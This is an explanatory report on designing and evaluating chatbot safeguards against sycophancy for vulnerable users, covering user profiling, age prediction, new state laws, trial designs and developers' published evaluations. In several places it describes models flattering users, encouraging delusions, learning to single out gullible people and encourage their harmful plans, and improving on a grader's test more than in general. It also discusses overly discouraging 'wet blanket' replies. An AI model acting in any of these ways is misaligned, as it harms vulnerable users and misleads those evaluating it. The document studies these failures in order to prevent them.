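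Profiling can also be paternalistic. An adult who has managed bipolar disorder for 20 years may resent a chatbot that becomes guarded whenever the illness comes up. The objection is weaker when a state such as mania impairs someone's judgement, or when they have agreed to the protection in advance. LaMontagne notes that some companies already offer a menu of personalities. Letting users choose how frank a chatbot is would respect their wishes, but the people who most want flattery may be the ones it harms.

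A record of which users are vulnerable could put them at greater risk. Williams and colleagues showed that training on users' approval can teach a model to recognise gullible people and encourage their harmful plans. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that giving models an accurate profile of the user made them agree inappropriately more often. A developer who tells a model that a user is lonely therefore needs to check that the model doesn't respond with more flattery.

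Flagging a conversation instead of a person avoids some of these problems. If a user writes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts, the chatbot can respond carefully without the company permanently labeling the account. It also suits users whose vulnerability is temporary. In the earlier example, 96% of Ana's expected harm came from the one conversation she had during a crisis.

However, a delusion may develop over months of conversations that each look harmless. Signs of illness are also rarer among messages than among users. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. If a tool judged each message separately with the same sensitivity and specificity as before, fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. A mistake would do less damage, though, if it affected only the next reply.

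### Safeguards in use

Several of ChatGPT's safeguards respond to what happens in a conversation. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it was moving sensitive conversations to safer models, had expanded access to crisis hotlines and had added reminders to take breaks during long sessions. It had also trained the default model to avoid affirming ungrounded beliefs that may be linked to distress. This training applies to all users, although OpenAI designed it with vulnerable users in mind.

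Other safeguards depend on age. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced that OpenAI would estimate whether an account on ChatGPT's consumer plans probably belongs to someone under 18. Teenagers who give their age when they sign up already get extra protection. According to Android Authority, OpenAI applies the under-18 settings when the system can't determine a user's age. This protects more teenagers but also restricts more adults.

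OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that the age estimate can change, so an account may switch from the adult version to the teenage one. Adults can remove the restrictions by verifying their age, for example with a selfie, which requires giving personal information to an outside company. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes OpenAI calling this "a privacy compromise for adults" that OpenAI considers worthwhile. Parents can set rest periods, and The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls out age prediction to apply teen safeguards in ChatGPT* reports that they can also be notified when the system detects acute distress in their child.

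Teenagers are far more common than people with psychosis, so a tool that predicts age would be right about a larger share of the people it flags. If a tenth of users were under 18, the tool with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity would be right about 91% of them. But age is a rough proxy for vulnerability to sycophancy. The sycophancy trials recruited adults, so they can't show whether flattery affects teenagers more. A safeguard for teenagers also wouldn't protect an adult in a manic episode.

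### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) combines universal and targeted duties. It covers companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions, but not bots used only for purposes such as customer service. To offer a companion chatbot to anyone, an operator must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service.

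Operators have extra duties towards users they know to be minors. They must tell these users that the chatbot is artificial, remind them at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures to prevent sexually explicit content. From July 2027, operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals they issued. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The bill does not mention sycophancy.

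These extra duties apply only when an operator "knows" that a user is a minor, which gives operators a reason not to find out. California addressed this with a further law in September 2026. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections for minors. *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that bills signed the same day also limit chatbot sessions.

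In October 2026, New York's governor signed a law that will prohibit 12 kinds of chatbot behaviour towards minors from 1 January 2027. Popular AI (2026) reports in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too* that one of the prohibited behaviours is "flattery or sycophancy", but says the law leaves unclear where encouragement becomes flattery. Providers must offer more than one way of checking age, including one that doesn't require government identification, and must delete the age data afterwards (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*).

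Popular AI points out that operators can instead remove the prohibited features for all users in New York. An operator that removed flattery for all these users would not need to guess their ages for that purpose, and adults would also get the franker chatbot, whether or not they wanted it.

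## Evaluating a targeted safeguard

A targeted safeguard can work as intended and hardly change the average rate of harm. In the population of one million described above, halving the risk of serious harm for the 10,000 vulnerable users would prevent 250 cases, but the overall rate would fall only from 0.248% to 0.223%. A trial would need about 590,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. If it enrolled only vulnerable users, it would need about 900 in each arm.

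The average outcome can also improve while vulnerable users get worse. For example, a safeguard that makes the chatbot contradict everybody more often could help most users but make people with delusions feel attacked and cling to their beliefs.

| | Risk, vulnerable users | Risk, everyone else | Overall rate | Cases per million users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No safeguard | 5% | 0.2% | 0.248% | 2,480 |
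| Targeted safeguard | 2.5% | 0.2% | 0.223% | 2,230 |
| Blunt safeguard | 7% | 0.15% | 0.219% | 2,185 |

A company that looked only at the overall rate would choose the blunt safeguard. If every case is equally bad, that is the right choice, because it results in 45 fewer cases per million. But the company would not know that it had harmed another 200 vulnerable people. A trial with about 2,200 vulnerable users in each arm would be enough to detect the rise in their rate of harm from 5% to 7%.

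### A trial that randomises the safeguard

As in the trials of franker chatbots proposed earlier, researchers can compare the safeguard with the product people already use. A trial could work like this:

1. Randomly assign each account either to the current product or to the same product with the safeguard, and keep it in that arm throughout.
2. Run the tool that flags vulnerable users in both arms, but let it trigger the safeguard in only one. In the other arm, it silently records whom it would have flagged.
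3. Assess some of the flagged and unflagged users in both arms independently, to find out who really is vulnerable.
4. Compare the arms separately for vulnerable users whom the tool flagged, vulnerable users whom it missed, and other users whom it flagged by mistake.
5. Follow everyone for months, including people who stop using the chatbot.

The table shows what such a trial might find with a million users in each arm. The tool has the same sensitivity (90%) and specificity (99%) as before. The safeguard halves the risk for the vulnerable users it reaches, but raises it from 0.2% to 0.3% for people flagged by mistake, perhaps because a guarded chatbot discourages them from asking for help.

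| Group | Users per arm | Cases, silent flag | Cases, safeguard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerable, flagged | 9,000 | 450 | 225 |
| Vulnerable, missed | 1,000 | 50 | 50 |
| Others, flagged by mistake | 9,900 | 20 | 30 |
| Others, not flagged | 980,100 | 1,960 | 1,960 |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 2,480 | 2,265 |

Among all flagged users, the rate falls from 2.5% to 1.35%. Detecting this drop takes about 2,300 flagged users per arm, which means running the tool on about 120,000 accounts per arm. Detecting the change in the overall rate would take about 800,000 accounts per arm.

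Without the silent flag, the company would have no fair comparison for its flagged users. Their rate of 1.35% is more than five times the rate among all users of the current product, so the safeguard would seem to be causing serious harm. Comparing flagged users before and after the flag would make the safeguard look more effective than it is, because a tool that looks for signs of crisis flags people when they are doing especially badly, and many of them would recover without any safeguard.

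Researchers should group people by their first flag only, because the safeguard can change what people write afterward. Some may learn to hide the signs that triggered it. Later flags are therefore outcomes, like trust reported after a conversation.

The silent flag raises an ethical problem, because the company would identify people who may be in danger and then withhold the safeguard from half of them. The company can reduce this problem by keeping every existing protection, such as crisis hotlines, in both arms and testing only what the new safeguard adds. An independent board could watch the results and stop the trial early. Withholding the safeguard is still hard to defend unless there is real doubt about whether it helps.

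### Finding the vulnerable users whom the tool missed

Flagged users are easy to assess because about half of them are vulnerable. Only about one in 980 unflagged users is vulnerable, so researchers would need to interview about 98,000 of them at random to find 100 whom the safeguard missed. They could instead send a short questionnaire to a large sample, interview everyone who scores high and a few who score low, and weight the results to represent all unflagged users.

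The safeguard never reaches the missed users, so it should have no effect on them. If their outcomes differ clearly between the trial's arms, researchers should suspect a fault, such as a tool that worked differently in the two arms. In the table, missed users account for 50 of the 275 cases that remain among vulnerable users, and only a better tool or a universal safeguard could prevent those 50.

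Like the questions about loneliness discussed earlier, the assessment may itself affect people. Assessing both arms the same way keeps the comparison fair, but the result then describes people who have answered such questions, and most users haven't.

### A limit on harm to everyone else

A trial may be too small to detect harm among people flagged by mistake, so researchers should set a non-inferiority margin in advance, which is the largest worsening they would accept. The safeguard passes if

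estimated increase in risk + 1.96 × standard error < margin

The benefit to vulnerable users suggests how large the margin can be. The safeguard prevents 225 cases among them. It would therefore do more harm than good if it caused more than 225 cases among the 9,900 people flagged by mistake, a rise of 2.3 percentage points. A margin of 0.5 points would allow at most 50 extra cases. If the true increase is zero, a trial with about 1,250 wrongly flagged people in each arm has an 80% chance of passing this test. Finding that many would require flagging about 2,400 users per arm.

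A safeguard that changes replies for everyone needs a much tighter margin. If it prevented 250 cases among vulnerable users, a rise of 0.025 percentage points in the case rate among the other 990,000 would cancel the gain. A margin of 0.01 points would limit the extra cases to 99, but a trial would need about 3.1 million people in each arm to have the same chance of passing. Smaller companies could use a graded outcome instead, such as a wellbeing score. Ruling out a drop of 0.02 standard deviations takes about 39,000 people per arm, though a small average drop could still hide a few serious cases.

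### Outcomes that users can't judge

Users' ratings are a poor measure of a safeguard, because people often don't notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, the small study of novices described earlier, participants' ratings of properties such as helpfulness and reliability gave little sign that they had noticed how sycophancy affected the replies. One participant who thought they had performed worse with the more sycophantic chatbot blamed their own questions. Another thought the chatbot had offered no alternative ideas because their questions weren't open-ended.

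Relying on approval has already caused one failure. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 and explained, in a statement quoted by Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. Engagement is no better as an outcome measure, because a user who spends less time with the chatbot may have recovered, switched to a competitor or gone into hospital.

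The follow-up surveys suggested earlier for a stepped roll-out could ask whether people reconciled after a quarrel, stopped taking a medicine, lost a job or sought treatment. Six months is long enough for some delusions to develop and some friendships to end. If more people drop out of the surveys in one arm than in the other, the researchers should try hardest to reach those people, since they may have left because they were ill or because the safeguard annoyed them.

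Researchers also need to know what the chatbot did. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) notes that few studies have measured an agent's behaviour turn by turn and connected it to how users fare. The first randomised trial of a generative therapy chatbot, for instance, reported changes in symptoms and monitored conversations for safety, but did not analyse the conversations systematically. If a safeguard fails to help, transcripts can show whether the chatbot ignored it or followed it without benefiting the user.

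Opt-in safeguards need a different design. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature, for example, alerts a person the user has chosen when the user may need support. People who switch it on may be more worried about themselves, or have closer friends, than people who don't, so comparing the two groups would be misleading. Researchers can instead randomise who is invited to use it. Suppose a fifth of invited users accept, and the rate of crises is 4.8% among everyone invited and 5% among those not invited. Dividing the difference of 0.2 percentage points by one fifth shows that the feature lowered the risk by 1 percentage point among those who accepted because of the invitation. This assumes that the invitation had no effect on people who ignored it.

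### Four ways to summarise the results

A company comparing safeguards may want a single number for each. Let w be a group's share of all users, r its risk of serious harm, and s the severity of a typical case in that group. Four possible summaries are:

average = Σ w × r

worst group = the highest r in any group

tail average = mean r among the share α of users with the highest risk

severity-weighted average = Σ w × r × s

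The table applies them to the targeted and blunt safeguards, with α set at 2% and cases in the vulnerable group counted as four times as bad as others. The last column shows the improvement from the targeted safeguard divided by its standard error in a trial with 100,000 people per arm, 1,000 of them vulnerable. A value of 2.8 corresponds to 80% power.

| Summary | No safeguard | Targeted | Blunt | Targeted improvement / standard error |
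| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average | 0.248% | 0.223% | 0.219% | 1.2 |
| Worst group | 5% | 2.5% | 7% | 2.9 |
| Tail average | 2.6% | 1.35% | 3.6% | 2.9 |
| Severity-weighted average | 0.398 | 0.298 | 0.429 | 2.5 |

Only the average favours the blunt safeguard. By the other three, it is worse than no safeguard at all.

Judging a safeguard by the average rate encourages companies to prevent cases wherever that is easiest. The average doesn't depend on how the groups are defined, so it is hard to manipulate in a randomised trial but easy to manipulate when a company compares one year with the next. If the number of users who aren't vulnerable doubled, the average would fall from 0.248% to 0.224% without anyone being safer. Halving the risk for vulnerable users would lower it only slightly more.

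The worst-group measure covers only the group at highest risk. A safeguard that cut vulnerable users' risk from 5% to 2.5% but raised everyone else's from 0.2% to 2% would improve the measure, even though cases per million users would rise from 2,480 to 20,050. A company could also improve its score by redrawing the groups. If it put the 10,000 vulnerable users and 90,000 others in a single "at risk" group, that group's risk would be only 0.68% at the original rates.

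Dividing users into more groups makes that trick harder but adds noise, as testing many traits does. If 20 groups of 1,000 people all face a 2% risk, the worst group will typically appear to face about 2.8%. Researchers who use this measure should name the groups beforehand, or find the worst group in one half of the data and measure its risk in the other.

A tail average requires researchers to rank people by risk before the trial, though it doesn't require named groups. They can't average the worst 2% of outcomes, as they could with a graded outcome, because fewer than 2% of users come to serious harm. The result would be the overall average divided by 0.02, which adds no information. Whoever builds the ranking can also influence the result. If the risk model misses people who hide their illness, they won't be in the tail, and harm to them won't affect the score. A larger α includes more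 ordinary users and moves the measure closer to the overall average.

Weighting cases by severity best reflects a safeguard's purpose, but the result depends on the weights. The blunt safeguard adds 200 cases among vulnerable users and prevents 495 among others, so it does net harm if vulnerable users' cases are more than about 2.5 times as bad as other users' cases. Someone who knew the results could choose a weight of 2 or 4 to get the answer they wanted. Patients, families and clinicians could help set the weights before the trial. Large weights on rare events also make the measure noisier, because the result then depends on a few cases.

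### Whether the average should keep a veto

A company could use one of the other measures to choose a safeguard but refuse to release any that made the average worse. The reason for this veto is that the average counts every user. Without it, a company that cared only about the worst-off group could adopt the safeguard that causes 20,050 cases. The people harmed might go unnoticed because they would have no particular diagnosis or advocate. The veto also protects against mistakes about who is vulnerable, because a safeguard designed for the wrong group could still show up as harmful in the average.

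A veto on any safeguard that raises the average risk can block some worth having. For example, a safeguard might halve vulnerable users' risk but raise everyone else's from 0.2% to 0.23%. The number of cases per million users would rise from 2,480 to 2,527, so the veto would apply. But if a case among vulnerable users is four times as bad as one among other users, total harm would fall by almost a fifth. The veto may also be hard to apply. In a trial with 100,000 people per arm, the average could appear to get worse by chance even if the safeguard worked. But if the company required statistically significant evidence of worsening, the veto would rarely block a safeguard.

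The choice of which average can rule out a safeguard matters more than whether any average can. A drop in average satisfaction should not rule one out, because many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, as Ibrahim and colleagues found. There is a much stronger case for rejecting a safeguard if it raises average serious harm, weighted by severity, by more than a margin fixed in advance. Harm to the vulnerable group should also be enough on its own to reject it, since a large enough gain for everyone else could outweigh almost any harm to 1% of users.

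### How developers measure sycophancy

Developers mostly report averages, and they usually measure the model's replies instead of what happens to users. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from both common kinds of reply test. On a fixed set of messages, the main GPT-5 model's sycophancy score was 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

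The second result came from A/B tests, in which a company gives different versions of a product to different users, and from a random sample of replies. Heavy users have more influence on such a sample because they receive more replies. It also contains few conversations with people in crisis. At the rate OpenAI estimates, a sample of 10,000 messages would include about one with signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI acknowledged that emotional dependency and distress, though important, are hard to measure partly because they appear to be rare. It had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and a model trained on a particular grader's scores may improve more on that grader's test than in general.

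For its *System Card* (2026) on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, Anthropic had one AI model probe the new model in about 4,100 simulated conversations and another score the transcripts on several dozen qualities. These included sycophancy and encouragement of user delusion, which was defined as an extreme form of sycophancy that involves a broader break with reality. The published scores are averages over all the conversations, including many on subjects where a given problem is unlikely to arise.

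Averaging across sessions dilutes the effect here too. If 1% of the sessions could bring out encouragement of delusion, and a new model scored 3 points worse in those on a scale that goes up to 10, its average would change by 0.03. Anthropic warns that the absolute scores are hard to interpret for this reason and are useful mainly for comparing models, but dilution also shrinks the differences between models. Anthropic says the audit's likely blind spots also include very long interactions, in which delusions may develop, and languages other than English.

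The audit does measure some harms to other users. One score measures "wet blanket" replies, which are excessively discouraging, dismissive or moralising. Mythos 5.1 was less sycophantic than earlier models but did worse than Mythos 5 on this score and on warmth. Anthropic found a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 5, where sycophancy had fallen markedly but wet-blanket replies had increased slightly.

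Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. In an earlier account of its work on users' wellbeing, Anthropic reported that three Claude models scored 70% to 85% lower than their predecessor, Opus 4.1, on sycophancy and encouragement of delusion in its audit. It also had the models continue real conversations in which an older model might already have been sycophantic. Opus 4.5 changed course appropriately in 10% of these, Sonnet 4.5 in 16.5% and Haiku 4.5 in 37%. Anthropic attributes Haiku's better result to training that emphasised pushing back, which users could find excessive, and says it had reduced this tendency in Opus. An average over new conversations would not show this weakness, which matters most to someone already deep in a delusional conversation.

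### Tests of sensitive conversations

Developers test conversations about mental illness and self-harm separately, so other topics don't dilute those results. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of ChatGPT's default model. The share of replies that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6% when users showed signs of delusions, psychosis or mania, and from 50.7% to 97.6% in tests of emotional reliance.

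These gains probably overstate the improvement for real users. OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the August version was bound to score low, and a different model might have done better on them even without being safer overall. OpenAI says the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. Its figures also give limited evidence of the effect on everyone else, with accuracy on a test of factual questions falling from 46% to 44%.

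A model's results can depend heavily on the product it is used in. In simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Claude Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout in 60% of conversations through the API and 94% on Anthropic's website, where it receives additional instructions. This is close to a test with and without a safeguard, but the safeguard applies to all users and the users are simulated. The margin of error for the API figure is 14 points, so the test can't show whether Fable 5.1 is safer than its predecessor, Fable 5, which scored 58%.

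By September 2026, OpenAI was testing models with its protections for teenagers in place. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers six kinds of risk to users under 18, including self-harm, eating disorders and emotional reliance, and reports that Astra did better than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on all six. Because the protections were in place, these tests compare the two models and don't show how much the protections help. Astra also did better in long conversations with simulated users about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, where the score was the share of its messages that broke no policy. One terrible reply among 50 would lower a conversation's score by only 2 percentage points.

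These published results distinguish free users from paying ones, teenagers from adults, and one product from another, but not vulnerable users from everyone else in real use. The closest equivalent is the outside audit by Weilnhammer and colleagues, which used simulated patients and scored sycophancy separately.

### Tests with real users

No published trial seems to have randomised a targeted safeguard among a chatbot's real users and reported the effects on them. OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-5 randomised a change meant for all users, and the published results describe the model's replies, not the effects on users. The trial of warning labels described earlier measured effects on people, but it assigned the labels regardless of vulnerability.

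OpenAI has compared ChatGPT's replies with and without "safety summaries", which give the model context about signs of risk that emerge over time. The summaries are for use when a user may harm themselves or others. Neuronfeed, a news site, reports that safe responses improved by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases that spanned several conversations, and by 52% in cases of harm to others. It also reports that the summaries scored an average of 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some may misdescribe the user.

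For everyday chats, OpenAI found that replies remained "broadly comparable" and that users had no meaningful preference between the two versions. This is an informal check on whether the safeguard leaves users who are not at risk worse off. It would be stronger with a margin set in advance and an outcome other than preference. It should also separately assess healthy people whom the system wrongly treats as at risk, because they are the most likely to be worse off and everyday chats may include very few of them.

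OpenAI already has most of what a full trial would need, since it runs A/B tests and has tools that detect signs of distress. It would have to run those tools silently in the comparison arm, assess a sample of users independently and ask people in both arms how they were doing six months later.
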